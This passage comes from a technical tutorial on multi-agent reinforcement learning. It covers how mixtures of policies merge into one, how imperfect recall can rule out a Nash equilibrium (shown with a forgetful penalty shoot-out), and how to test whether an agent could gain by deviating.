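2. The best deviations are the same. Suppose agent $i$ switches to some policy $\pi_i'$. It has an equivalent mixed strategy, whose return is a weighted average over the agent's rows in the table, so $\pi_i'$ earns no more than the best row. But each row is a deterministic plan, which is itself a policy that the agent may use. The most that agent $i$ can earn by deviating is therefore the value of the best row, whether one searches among policies or in the table.

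Each agent's deviation gain is the difference between the number in step 2 and the number in step 1, so it is the same on both sides, and so is the smallest ε that works. ∎

The translation loses nothing, not even a constant factor, and it works in both directions. The easy half of Kuhn's theorem turns a trained joint policy into $\sigma$. The other half, which needs perfect recall, turns an equilibrium of the table, such as the one Nash's theorem guarantees, into a joint policy that is also an equilibrium.

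Step 1 fails if the agents share a random seed, because the probability of a full history no longer splits into one factor per agent. Step 2 fails if the policy class leaves out some of the plans, because the best row may be a deviation that no allowed policy can carry out, as with the rescuers who had to ignore their signals.

### Merging several policies into one

Suppose that an agent has policies $\pi^1, \ldots, \pi^K$, draws policy $k$ with probability $w_k$ at the start of each episode, and keeps it until the end. Heinrich and colleagues prove that the following single policy is realisation-equivalent (they state it for two policies, and repeating the step covers any number):

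$$\mu(a \mid h) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, x_k(h)\, \pi^k(a \mid h)}{\sum_k w_k\, x_k(h)},$$

where $x_k(h)$ is the probability with which policy $k$ would have chosen the past actions recorded in $h$.

The formula is Bayes' rule. It updates the probability that each policy was drawn, given the agent's history $h$, and $\mu$ plays the average of the policies weighted by these updated probabilities. The probability of the observations in $h$ cancels because, given the agent's past actions, they depend on chance and on the other agents, who don't know which policy the agent drew, so it is the same factor for every $k$.

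Suppose an agent moves left or right twice. Policy A goes left on the first move with probability 0.9 and always goes left on the second. Policy B goes left on the first move with probability 0.1 and always goes right on the second. The agent draws A or B with equal probability.

| History | Probability that the agent drew A | Probability of left, correct policy | Probability of left, plain average |
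|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| after left | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| after right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The correct policy chooses the first move by a fair coin toss and repeats that move with probability 0.9. Averaging the action probabilities of A and B at each history instead gives a policy that chooses each move by a separate fair coin toss. Left-left has probability 0.45 under both the correct policy and the mixture, but 0.25 under the plain average.

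This can change an equilibrium claim. Suppose an opponent watches the first move and bets on whether the second will be the same, winning 1 from the agent if it is right and paying 1 if it is wrong. If the opponent bets at random, both expected payoffs are 0. Against the plain average, no betting rule does better than 0, and the agent cannot improve either, so the plain average and random betting form an exact Nash equilibrium. Against the agent that draws A or B, always betting on "same" wins 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per episode. A researcher who evaluates the averaged policy would report a deviation gain of 0 for an agent that an opponent can beat by 0.8. Averaging can also make the agent look worse than it is. If the agent earns 1 for two equal moves, the mixture earns 0.9 and the plain average only 0.5.

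In code, the only difference can be the position of the line that draws a policy. An agent that draws a policy when the episode resets plays the mixture, and one that redraws at every step plays the plain average.

### Fictitious play, regret minimisation and populations

In *fictitious play*, each agent repeatedly computes a best response to the average of the others' past strategies, then adds that response to its own average. In two-player zero-sum games the averages converge to a Nash equilibrium, though the individual best responses may cycle for ever. The average is a mixture over whole-game strategies, so playing it is the same as picking one past iteration uniformly at random at the start of each game and following its policy to the end (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025, *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*).

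Heinrich and colleagues apply the merging formula at each iteration, so an agent needs to store only one policy. The work grows linearly with the number of game states, whereas it would grow exponentially in a version that uses the payoff table. Suppose the current average chooses left or right with equal probability at both moves, the new best response is "left, left", and the two get equal weight. The new average goes left first with probability 0.75. After a left move, the best response counts twice as much as the old average, because it always goes left first and the old average does so only half the time. So the new probability of a second left is (0.5 + 2 × 1)/3 = 5/6. Left-left now has probability 0.75 × 5/6 = 0.625, which is halfway between 0.25 under the old average and 1 under the best response. The probabilities after a right move stay the same, because the best response never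 goes right first.

In larger games a neural network can learn the average from data. If the researcher samples whole episodes from the mixture and trains a network to predict the agent's action from its history, the sampling applies the weights $x_k(h)$ automatically, because a policy that rarely reaches $h$ rarely contributes an example there. Heinrich and colleagues prove this for opponents who keep to one fixed strategy during the sampling and give every action some probability. If an opponent never plays an action, the samples contain none of the histories that follow it. If the opponents' strategies change along with the agent's, observations become evidence about which policy the agent was using, and the probabilities of those observations no longer cancel.

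Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, built a poker program on this idea. At the start of each episode, an agent chooses to play either its current best-response network or its average network, and it stores its actions for training the average network only when it plays the best response. The store is a reservoir, a random sample of everything the agent has ever stored, so old best responses keep their share of the average. When they replaced the reservoir with a sliding window of recent play, training diverged in Leduc poker, a game with a six-card deck and two betting rounds.

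In counterfactual regret minimisation, too, usually only the average strategy converges, and computing that average again requires the weights $x_k(h)$. *Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) changes how the algorithm samples random events but still outputs this reach-weighted average. Deep CFR, a neural version, trains a separate network to approximate the average strategy. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) proves that training this network can introduce errors even if every network fits its data perfectly, because the data are a finite sample.

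Steinberger's alternative is to keep the networks from all iterations and draw one at the start of each game. No opponent can tell from the play whether the program does this or computes the merged policy explicitly. In Leduc poker the resulting strategy was less exploitable than Deep CFR's. Storage isn't much of an obstacle, as he estimates that 25,000 such networks would take up about 10 GB. To get the full action distribution at a given history, a program has to evaluate the formula with every stored network, which takes a few seconds in poker.

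Population methods have the same structure. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which train new policies against weighted mixtures of old ones and draw one fixed opponent policy per episode. The final equilibrium candidate is a mixture, so testing it exactly requires merging its policies or sampling from them correctly. MALib, a software library for training populations of agents, merges each weighted population into one policy before computing the players' deviation gains.

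*Fusion-PSRO* (2024) takes a weighted average of the parameters of past policies, on the grounds that for similar networks this approximates an ensemble to first order. But an ensemble that averages its members' outputs at each history is the plain average, which gave 0.5 in the example with A and B, so even a perfect approximation would not reproduce the mixture. This does no harm in *Fusion-PSRO*, which uses the averaged network only as the starting point for training the next best response. Presenting such a network as the equilibrium strategy would be a mistake.

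Researchers can avoid the conversion by training a single policy that is meant to be near equilibrium on its own. Rudolph and colleagues compared methods over 7,000 training runs on five games with millions of information states. Methods based on fictitious play, population mixtures or regret minimisation did no better than ordinary policy-gradient methods, which use the final network as the candidate equilibrium strategy.

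### Histories that leave out the agent's own actions

Everything so far assumes that an agent's history contains its own past actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, defines histories that way, and so do Rudolph and colleagues. The observation histories in the textbook by Albrecht and colleagues give perfect recall only if the observations reveal the agent's own actions.

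An agent's observations often reveal its past actions. In Kuhn poker the betting is public, and a robot that sees its position before and after a move can usually tell which way it went. Some of the textbook's examples, such as robot soccer, include the agent's last action in the observation. But in general, *perfect recall* requires the agent to remember its past actions as well as its observations. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) defines its version of the condition in terms of both what the agent did and what it knew when it decided.

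To see what can go wrong, suppose an agent moves left or right twice and receives only blank observations. An opponent who sees nothing guesses a side. The agent wins 1 from the opponent if both moves are to the same side and the opponent guessed the other. Otherwise the payoff is 0. An agent that remembers its first move can choose that move by tossing a coin and then repeat it, which wins half the time whatever the opponent guesses.

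An agent that conditions only on its observations can't tell at the second step whether it first moved left or right, because it has seen two blanks either way. If it goes left with probability $p$ at the first step and $q$ at the second, it wins with probability $pq$ when the opponent guesses right and $(1-p)(1-q)$ when the opponent guesses left. The smaller of these probabilities is at most 1/4. The mixed strategy that plays left-left or right-right with probability 1/2 each wins half the time against either guess, so none of this agent's policies is equivalent to it.

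Once duplicate plans are removed, the payoff table is the same whether or not an agent's policy conditions on its past actions, because a deterministic agent can reconstruct those actions from its observations and its plan. The table therefore doesn't reveal the problem. If a given joint policy conditions only on observation histories, the best row is still available to a deviator, so the deviation gains are still the ones in the table and a claim that the joint policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium still holds. But an equilibrium of the table may not correspond to any such joint policy, and the merging formula may give a policy that the agent cannot represent.

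Recurrent networks have this flaw if they receive only observations. The network outputs probabilities and the sampling code then draws the action, so the network's hidden state does not record which action was drawn unless a later observation reveals it. Adding the previous action to the network's input at each step fixes this.

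## Policies that forget: when no equilibrium exists

Many trained policies forget far more than their own last action. A feedforward network receives only the latest observation. Frame stacking adds the few observations before it, and a transformer with a truncated context receives as many steps as fit into its window. Nothing outside the input can influence the action, so histories with the same input form one information set. A player has *imperfect recall* if at least one of its information sets contains positions it reached through different observations or actions of its own.

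Designers often want policies that forget. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, mention a driving assistant that is not allowed to store data about the driver, and the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em, which dropped details of the past so that they could represent the present in more detail. Researchers also model a team with limited communication as one forgetful player, because each member acts without knowing what the others have just seen.

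If policies forget facts that still matter, a game among them may have no Nash equilibrium, and then training cannot reach one. Forgetting facts that no longer matter does no harm.

### Forgetting and absentmindedness

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes *forgetful* agents, which have lost an observation or the outcome of an earlier decision, from *absentminded* ones. An absentminded agent can't tell whether it has made a decision before, because the same information set comes up twice in one episode. A feedforward network is absentminded whenever an observation recurs within an episode, since it must use the same action probabilities each time. Adding a step counter to its input removes the absentmindedness, but the network is still forgetful.

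The standard example of absentmindedness is a driver who passes two motorway exits that look alike. In the version that Fox and colleagues use, the first exit pays 0, the second pays 4 and driving on to the end pays 1. A driver who leaves with probability 1/3 at each exit earns (2/3)(1/3) × 4 + (2/3)² × 1 = 4/3 on average. A driver with a deterministic plan either takes the first exit and earns 0, or drives to the end and earns 1. Choosing between these plans at random before the trip therefore earns at most 1, which is less than the driver can earn by randomising at each exit.

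An agent that is forgetful but not absentminded has the opposite problem, in that some of its mixed strategies have no equivalent policy. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) restates a second result of Kuhn's, that without absentmindedness, mixed and behavioral strategies are equivalent only under perfect recall.

### The forgetful penalty shoot-out

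The agent in the previous section that moves twice and remembers neither move is playing a version of what Tewolde and colleagues call the forgetful penalty shoot-out. They adapted it from the counterexample in Wichardt (2008), *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*. A shooter picks a side twice, once before the whistle and once just before kicking, and a keeper dives to one side. The keeper loses 1 to the shooter if the two picks agree and the dive goes the other way, and loses nothing otherwise.

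Let the shooter pick left with probability $p$ the first time and $q$ the second, and let the keeper dive left with probability $k$. The shooter's expected payoff is

$$U(p, q, k) = pq(1-k) + (1-p)(1-q)k.$$

As shown in the previous section, the shooter can guarantee at most 1/4. The guarantee is the smaller of $pq$ and $(1-p)(1-q)$. These two numbers multiply to $p(1-p) \cdot q(1-q)$, which is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. Two fair coin tosses guarantee 1/4.

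A shooter who plays a best response to the keeper always earns at least 1/2. Against any $k$, picking left twice earns $1-k$ and picking right twice earns $k$, and one of these is at least 1/2. A keeper who picks a side by a fair coin toss holds the shooter to exactly 1/2.

These two values rule out an equilibrium. If the shooter earns less than 1/2, it can gain by switching to whichever side the keeper covers less. If it earns more than 1/4, the keeper can gain by switching to the better dive. No payoff is both at least 1/2 and at most 1/4, so at every profile at least one player can gain by deviating.

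Suppose everyone tosses fair coins. The shooter earns 1/4 and could earn 1/2 by committing to one side, although changing either pick alone would gain it nothing. If the shooter commits to the left, the keeper dives left, the shooter switches to the right, and the cycle continues. Agents in matching pennies can cycle in the same way, but that game has an equilibrium in randomised policies and this one does not.

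Nash's theorem still guarantees an equilibrium for the payoff table, in which the shooter plays "left twice" and "right twice" with equal probability, but no memoryless policy can produce that mixture. Fox and colleagues trace the failure to a step in the standard existence proof, which requires any average of two best responses to be a best response. Against a keeper who tosses a fair coin, "left twice" and "right twice" each earn 1/2, but the policy halfway between them, $p = q = 1/2$, earns only 1/4.

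| What the shooter can do | Payoff it can guarantee | Payoff the keeper can hold it to | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise at each pick, without memory | 1/4 | 1/2 | none |
| Remember the first pick | 1/2 | 1/2 | exists |
| Draw one plan before play | 1/2 | 1/2 | exists |

A feedforward shooter that receives the same blank input at both picks is absentminded as well as forgetful, so it must use $p = q$. Its row of the table would match the first row.

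With Tewolde and colleagues' payoffs, the two values are 0 and 1 instead of 1/4 and 1/2. A payoff of 3 for a goal and −1 for anything else gives 0 and 1.

### The gap between the two values

The same reasoning works for every two-player zero-sum game, whatever the players may remember. Let $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ be the policy classes of the two players, let $U$ be player 1's return, and suppose that the maxima and minima below exist. Define

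$$\underline{v} = \max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi_1} \min_{\pi_2 \in \Pi_2} U(\pi_1, \pi_2), \qquad \bar v = \min_{\pi_2 \in \Pi_2} \max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi_1} U(\pi_1, \pi_2), \qquad \Delta = \bar v - \underline{v}.$$

The gap Δ is never negative. Tewolde and colleagues prove two statements about it:

- If Δ ≤ ε, the game has an ε-Nash equilibrium.
- If the game has an ε-Nash equilibrium, then Δ ≤ 2ε.

For the first statement, let player 1 use a policy that guarantees it $\underline{v}$, and let player 2 use one that holds player 1 to $\bar v$. The return then lies between these two values. By deviating, player 1 can raise it to at most $\bar v$ and player 2 can lower it to no less than $\underline{v}$, so neither gains more than Δ.

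For the second, take any profile $(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. Player 1's best response to $\pi_2$ earns at least $\bar v$, and player 2's best response to $\pi_1$ holds player 1 to at most $\underline{v}$. The two deviation gains therefore add up to at least Δ, and at an ε-Nash equilibrium they add up to at most 2ε. ∎

An exact equilibrium exists if and only if the gap Δ is zero. In the shoot-out, Δ = 1/4, so no memoryless profile is better than a 1/8-Nash equilibrium. With Tewolde and colleagues' payoffs, Δ = 1 and the limit is 1/2.

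In the shoot-out, the larger of the two players' deviation gains is always above 1/8, because no profile splits the gap of 1/4 evenly between them. The larger gain reaches its minimum at $p = q = 1/\sqrt 2 \approx 0.71$ and $k = 1/2$, where the shooter earns 0.293. The shooter could earn 0.5 by always picking the same side, and the keeper could hold the shooter to 0.086 by always diving left, so each can gain 0.207 by deviating.

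If the players' deviation gains fall during training and then plateau, the learning algorithm may be at fault. But a gap in the policy class produces the same plateau, and a better algorithm won't help in that case. The theorem covers only two-player zero-sum games, so researchers need other tools to tell the two cases apart when there are more players or the rewards are not opposed.

### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

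Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is very hard in general. Tewolde and colleagues show that it is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete to distinguish games that have an exact equilibrium from games that have no ε-Nash equilibrium, even with only two players, zero-sum payoffs and no absentmindedness. The class $\Sigma_2^P$ contains questions of the form "is there an $x$ such that every $y$ passes some easy test?" Here $x$ is a profile and $y$ a deviation. Computer scientists believe that the hardest such questions are harder than those in NP, which ask only whether some $x$ passes an easy test.

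Their proof places the shoot-out inside a larger game. Player 2 first chooses whether to quit, for a payoff of 0, or continue. If it continues, a fair coin decides whether the players enter the shoot-out or another game, Γ. Under Tewolde and colleagues' payoffs, player 2 can always hold the shooter to 0 or less, so it never has to lose anything in the shoot-out. If player 1 can guarantee at least 0 in Γ, player 2 may as well quit, so the shoot-out is never played and an equilibrium exists. If player 1 can't, player 2 wants to continue, play reaches the shoot-out with positive probability, and no profile is stable. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a forgetful player can guarantee at least 0 in Γ.

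These results measure difficulty relative to the size of the game tree. Fox and colleagues describe games by a graph of variables, which can be exponentially smaller than the tree, and the question is NEXPTIME-hard for games described this way. The list of transition and observation probabilities that defines a POSG can be similarly compact.

*Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) gives a simpler criterion for two-player games in which the players forget only their own past actions. Splitting each information set according to the player's own past actions restores the missing memory. The forgetful game has an equilibrium exactly when the game with memory has one that uses the same action probabilities in all the pieces of each split set. In the shoot-out with memory, the only equilibrium has the shooter go left after left and right after right. This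 strategy depends on the shooter's previous action, so the forgetful game has no equilibrium. Čermák and colleagues show that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is still NP-hard for zero-sum games of this kind, although a best response takes only polynomial time to compute.

Recent work turns the question into algebra. When agents randomise separately at each information set, their expected returns are polynomials in the action probabilities, as $U(p, q, k)$ is above. If nobody is absentminded, it is enough to test deviations to deterministic plans. An equilibrium of the shoot-out would therefore have to satisfy

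$$U \ge k, \quad U \ge 1-k, \quad U \le pq, \quad U \le (1-p)(1-q).$$

One can prove that such a system has no solution by writing suitable quantities as sums of squares, which can't be negative. For example, $1/4 - p(1-p) = (p - 1/2)^2$ shows that $p(1-p) \le 1/4$. This identity and the same one for $q$ show that the last two inequalities imply $U \le 1/4$, while the first two imply $U \ge 1/2$.

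Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, automate the search for such proofs. Their method finds a profile that satisfies the necessary conditions for an equilibrium, checks it for profitable deviations, and adds a constraint that excludes the profile if there is one. It eventually finds an equilibrium or certifies that none exists, and for almost all payoffs it does so in finitely many steps. If no player is absentminded, it can include all the deviation constraints from the start.

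The method is slow on all but small games. Zheng and colleagues timed its core computation on random single-player games with three actions at each information set and payoff polynomials of degree 4. It took an average of 0.02 seconds with two information sets and 2,669 seconds with nine. Local gradient search was faster on the larger games but less reliable, reaching the best policy in 71% to 88% of restarts on average, depending on game size, and in about 1% on some of the hardest instances. A gradient-trained best response can therefore underestimate how much a forgetful player could gain by deviating.

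*Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (Leon, Sakos and colleagues, 2025) studies concavity, a property that guarantees a Nash equilibrium. A game is *concave* if each player's return is a concave function of its own policy, so that averaging two policies never earns less than the average of their returns. Checking concavity is NP-hard in general, but sum-of-squares programs can certify almost all concave games. The shoot-out is not concave, because averaging "left twice" and "right twice" lowers the return from 1/2 to 1/4. A game that is not concave can still have an equilibrium.

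### Adding memory

The most direct remedy is to give the policy the information it lacks. This rarely requires the whole history. In the shoot-out, one bit recording the first pick is enough.

Fox and colleagues use a condition called *sufficient recall*, which is weaker than perfect recall but still guarantees an equilibrium in ordinary randomised policies. We can draw an arrow from one of an agent's decision rules to another whenever the best choice of the first depends on the second. The agent has sufficient recall if these arrows never form a loop. A memoryless shooter lacks sufficient recall because the best first pick depends on the rule for the second pick and vice versa. If the shooter remembers the first pick, repeating it is the best second move however it was chosen, so there is no loop. One can check the condition in polynomial time from the graph of the game.

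In a Markov game, every agent sees the full state. A policy that conditions only on the current state forgets the entire past, and it is absentminded if it uses the same rule at every step. Fox and colleagues note that an infinite-horizon game may have no equilibrium in such policies. However, Arlington Fink proved in 1964 that one always exists if rewards are discounted and the sets of states and actions are finite.

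### Drawing one policy per episode

Agents can also randomise over whole policies before play. The shooter needs only two feedforward networks, one that always goes left and one that always goes right, and a coin toss at the start of each episode to choose between them. Agents trained by a population method such as PSRO already play this way.

Tewolde and colleagues exclude this remedy from their model because sticking to an earlier random choice is a form of memory. The objection applies if the agent's hardware keeps nothing between steps, since the agent then can't store the choice of network either. If the agent forgets for privacy, as the driving assistant does, the remedy is acceptable, because a choice made before the trip contains no information about the driver.

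When agents are absentminded, the payoff table always has an equilibrium in mixtures of deterministic plans, but an agent may gain by deviating to an ordinary randomised policy. The driver's best mixture earns 1, and switching to a policy that leaves with probability 1/3 at each exit gains 1/3. Agents can avoid this problem by mixing over randomised policies too, which Fox and colleagues call a *behavioural mixture*. Every finite game has an equilibrium in such mixtures, by Irving Glicksberg's 1952 extension of Nash's theorem to continuous payoffs on compact sets of strategies.

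### Claiming an equilibrium only within a policy class

A researcher can instead keep the forgetful policies and claim only that no agent gains by switching to another policy of the same class. Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018) formalise a claim of this kind in *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks*, which studies generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fake data and another tries to detect it. Because finding an exact best response among all possible networks is intractable, they define a *resource-bounded best response* as the best strategy a player can compute with its limited resources. A pair of mixed strategies is a *resource-bounded Nash equilibrium* if neither player can improve by running its best-response computation once.

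This becomes an ordinary ε-Nash claim if both players' computations always come within ε of a true best response. In that case, a player that can't improve on its current return with the response it computes can't gain more than ε from the best one. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the resources include the architecture, the training budget and the number of restarts. A larger training budget can reveal deviations that a smaller one missed, but no budget lets a feedforward network use an observation it never receives.

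Weakening the claim doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium exists, since the shoot-out has none even within the memoryless class. Oliehoek and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the networks as a finite set of pure strategies and letting each player draw one at random, which is the remedy from the previous subsection.

Even if such an equilibrium exists, a player may gain by deviating to a policy with memory. Suppose that a guard enters the left or the right room and a thief sees which. One step later, the thief observes nothing and enters a room itself, winning 1 from the guard if the room is empty. A feedforward thief must choose based on the blank observation alone. If both players choose by tossing a fair coin, the thief wins half the time. No feedforward policy improves on this for either player, so the profile is an exact equilibrium within the class. A thief that stacks two frames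 remembers where the guard went and wins every time. Its deviation gain is 1/2, the largest possible at this profile.

Memory helps this deviator because the thief had forgotten an observation. As the previous section showed, memory adds nothing to a deviator's gain if agents forget only their own past actions, so an equilibrium among forgetful policies is still an equilibrium when deviators have memory. Čermák and colleagues give a game in which the players forget more than their own actions, and its only equilibrium among forgetful policies is no longer an equilibrium when deviators have memory.

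The reverse inference is always safe, because adding policies to the deviator's class cannot lower its deviation gain. If no full-history deviation from a profile of feedforward policies is profitable, no feedforward deviation is either. It therefore makes sense to choose the two classes separately, with small networks for the agents and as much memory as is feasible for the deviators that test them.

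### What a finite window costs

The result on truncated memory in *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* comes with an explicit ε, which holds even against deviators that remember everything. If agents use a window of length $\ell$ and no reward exceeds $\bar R$ in size, then

$$\varepsilon(\ell) = \frac{2\bar R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[4f(\ell) + 4\gamma\, g(\ell) + \max_i f_i(\ell)\right].$$

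The functions $f$, $g$ and $f_i$ measure how much the forgotten information still matters. The function $f$ bounds the error in beliefs about the hidden state and the agents' recent private information when those beliefs are computed from the window alone instead of all the common information. Each $f_i$ does the same for agent $i$'s beliefs, which also use its private information. The function $g$ bounds how much old private information affects what becomes public next.

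In the paper's example, one agent's actions influence a hidden state, all agents see the same noisy signal about it, and the other agents' private states are redrawn at every step. There $g = 0$ and the other functions equal $\alpha^\ell$, where $\alpha$ is below 1 if the next hidden state depends only weakly on the current one and the signals are noisy enough. The bound becomes $10\bar R \alpha^\ell/(1-\gamma)^2$. With rewards between −1 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the bound is $1000 \times 0.5^\ell$.

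| Window length | Bound on the deviation gain |
|---|---|
| 5 | 31 |
| 10 | 0.98 |
| 14 | 0.06 |

Returns in this game lie between −10 and 10, so no deviation can gain more than 20, and the bound for a window of 5 is uninformative. If the past fades more slowly, with $\alpha = 0.9$, the bound falls below 0.1 only once the window reaches 88. The true deviation gain may be much smaller, since the bound covers the worst case. But the number of possible common windows grows exponentially with their length. If the steering agent has two actions and the signal two values, there are $4^{14}$, or about 270 million, possible common windows of length 14.

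The truncated game always has an equilibrium, even though its players forget, because the paper constructs it as a discounted Markov game whose entire state is the common window. In this model, nothing the players have forgotten affects what happens next. Forgetting only causes an error between the model and the original game, and under the assumptions this error shrinks as the window grows.

In the shoot-out, the forgotten fact remains just as important over time. Suppose ten idle steps separate the two picks. The gap stays at 1/4 for every window too short to include the first pick, and falls to zero once the window includes it.

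## Testing a unilateral deviation: what changes and what stays fixed

When a game is too large for a payoff table, testing whether one agent could do better requires searching for a better policy for that agent while the other agents' policies stay fixed. This search is a single-agent problem, but its hidden state is larger than the environment's. The search supports different conclusions depending on whether the agent may change its whole policy at once, only a single decision, or each action probability by a tiny amount.

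### The deviator's single-agent problem

Fix every policy except agent $i$'s. Agent $i$ then faces a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the one-agent case of a POSG. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, write this POMDP out in full. Its hidden state is a pair $(s, h_{-i})$, the environment state together with the action-observation histories of all the other agents. When agent $i$ takes action $a_i$, one step goes as follows:

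1. The others draw their actions $a_{-i}$ from their fixed policies, given their histories.
2. The environment moves to a new state $s'$.
3. The others receive observations $o'_{-i}$, which join their histories along with their actions.
4. Agent $i$ receives its own observation and its reward.

The probability of a move in the hidden state is therefore

$$\Pr(s', a_{-i}, o'_{-i} \mid s, h_{-i}, a_i) = \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid h_{-i})\; T(s' \mid s, a)\; \Pr(o'_{-i} \mid a, s').$$

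The right-hand side depends only on the current pair, agent $i$'s action, and the outcome, so the pair is a Markov state. Every policy of agent $i$ has the same return in the POMDP as in the game, so an optimal policy for the POMDP is a best response to $\pi_{-i}$. If $V_i(\pi_{-i})$ is the return of that policy, agent $i$'s deviation gain is $V_i(\pi_{-i}) - U_i(\pi)$.

An agent in a POMDP loses nothing if it replaces its history with its *belief*, the probability of each hidden state given that history. Here the belief has to cover the others' histories too. To predict the next environment state, the deviator computes

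$$\Pr(s' \mid h_i, a_i) = \sum_{s,\, h_{-i}} b(s, h_{-i}) \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid h_{-i})\, T(s' \mid s, a).$$

The others' actions depend on $h_{-i}$, so a belief over $s$ alone is enough only if, given $s$, the deviator's own history provides no further information about $h_{-i}$. This condition holds in the rescuers' game because the partner's signal depends only on the victim's door.

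A belief over the environment state is usually not enough for a deviator to compute a best response. Suppose a lamp flashes red or green with equal probability and then goes dark. The deviator always sees the correct colour, and its partner sees the correct colour with probability 0.8. One step later, each picks left or right, and they earn 1 if they match. The partner goes left if it saw red and right if it saw green. The lamp is dark by then, so the deviator's belief over the environment state is the same after either flash, and a policy based only on that belief wins half the time. A belief over the partner's history assigns probability 0.8 to the partner having seen red after a red flash, and 0.2 after a green one. A deviator that uses this belief wins 80% of the time.

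The cost is the number of hidden states. A partner with two observations and two actions per step can have $2^{19}$, or about 524,000, different histories at step 10, and each has to be paired with every environment state. The hidden state can be smaller if the others forget. A feedforward partner contributes only its latest observation, and a recurrent one only its internal state. (In the recurrent case, Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling note, the model may have to specify the next hidden state and the deviator's observation jointly, because the partner's internal state need not store what the partner just observed.)

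Sometimes the deviator needs to know very little about the others. In a house-search example in the same paper, two robots look for a lost object, and the other robot's position affects the deviator's problem only through a shared flag showing that the object has been found. The deviator can drop the other robot from its model if it knows how likely the flag is to turn on, given what has happened in its own part of the problem. The paper proves that this kind of abstraction preserves the best-response value exactly.

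If the opponent draws one policy per episode from a mixture, the hidden state also has to include which policy it drew. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) proves this for opponents that randomise over policies with a fixed window of memory. The best response then solves a POMDP, even if every agent sees the full environment state, because the deviator does not see the draw. A researcher who tests a mixture from a population method such as PSRO should therefore give the deviator memory, so that it can infer during an episode which policy it is facing.

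### Fixed policies do not mean fixed actions

In a deviation test, each other agent's mapping from histories to action probabilities stays fixed. Their actions may still change, because the deviator's behaviour changes what they observe.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, repeated forever with a discount factor of 0.9, suppose both players use tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Both cooperate throughout, and each gets a return of −10. A player who switches to constant defection earns 0 once and −3 at every step after that, for a return of −27. Defecting once and then cooperating returns −12.6. No policy does better than −10 against tit-for-tat, so the deviation gain is zero.

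Suppose a researcher instead replays the partner's recorded actions, which are all "cooperate". Constant defection returns 0 against these actions, so the measured deviation gain is 10, although the true gain is zero. Evaluating a deviator on logged data from the other agents can cause this error, so the partner's policy has to run live against the deviator.

The opposite error is to let the other agents re-optimise. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating them as part of the environment is correct for a frozen profile but not while all of them are learning. If the partner's weights change between episodes in response to the deviator, $\pi_{-i}$ changes in the formula above, and the deviator no longer faces one fixed POMDP. The other policies can still learn within an episode. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling allow them to be learning algorithms such as Q-learning, because an algorithm that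 updates itself from its own history is still a fixed function of that history.

Some training methods deliberately let the opponent re-optimise. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) trains an agent against a "detective", an opponent network that takes the agent's policy as input and approximates a best response to it. When the agent's policy changes, the detective's behaviour changes too, even at the same point in the game. This is a good way to find policies that give a selfish opponent a reason to cooperate, but it does not test the Nash condition, which holds the opponent's policy fixed.

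### Whole-policy, one-step and gradient deviations

The Nash condition compares a policy with every alternative, including those that differ at every decision. Searching over whole policies takes a lot of computation, which makes smaller tests attractive. A *one-step deviation* changes the agent's choice at a single decision and keeps the rest of its policy fixed. A *gradient deviation* shifts the action probabilities very slightly, as each policy-gradient update does.

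Tests that change one choice at a time can miss large gains, even for a single player with perfect memory. Suppose that going left ends the game with a payoff of 1, while going right leads to a second choice between 0 and 2. The player plans to go left, and to take 0 if it ever reaches the second choice. Changing only the first choice gives it 0, a loss of 1. Changing only the second leaves its payoff at 1, because it still goes left and never reaches that choice. Changing both gives it 2, a gain of 1.

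Write $p$ for the probability of going right and $q$ for the probability of taking 2 afterwards. The expected return is $U = (1-p) + 2pq$, with derivatives

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial p} = 2q - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial U}{\partial q} = 2p.$$

At $p = q = 0$ the derivative in $p$ is −1 and the derivative in $q$ is 0, so no small change helps and gradient training stays there. A little initial exploration does not fix this. If training starts from $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0$, plain gradient ascent reduces $p$ to zero before $q$ has risen more than about 0.0001. If the agent must always keep $p$ at 0.01 or above, $q$ slowly climbs past one half, the derivative in $p$ becomes positive, and the agent learns to go right.

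The second derivative is small because the return from the start weights each decision by the probability of reaching it. The same weight appears in the policy gradient for Markov games, where all agents see the full state. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) uses this to bound the whole-policy gain:

$$\text{deviation gain} \;\le\; \max_s \frac{d'(s)}{d(s)} \times \text{(largest first-order gain)}.$$

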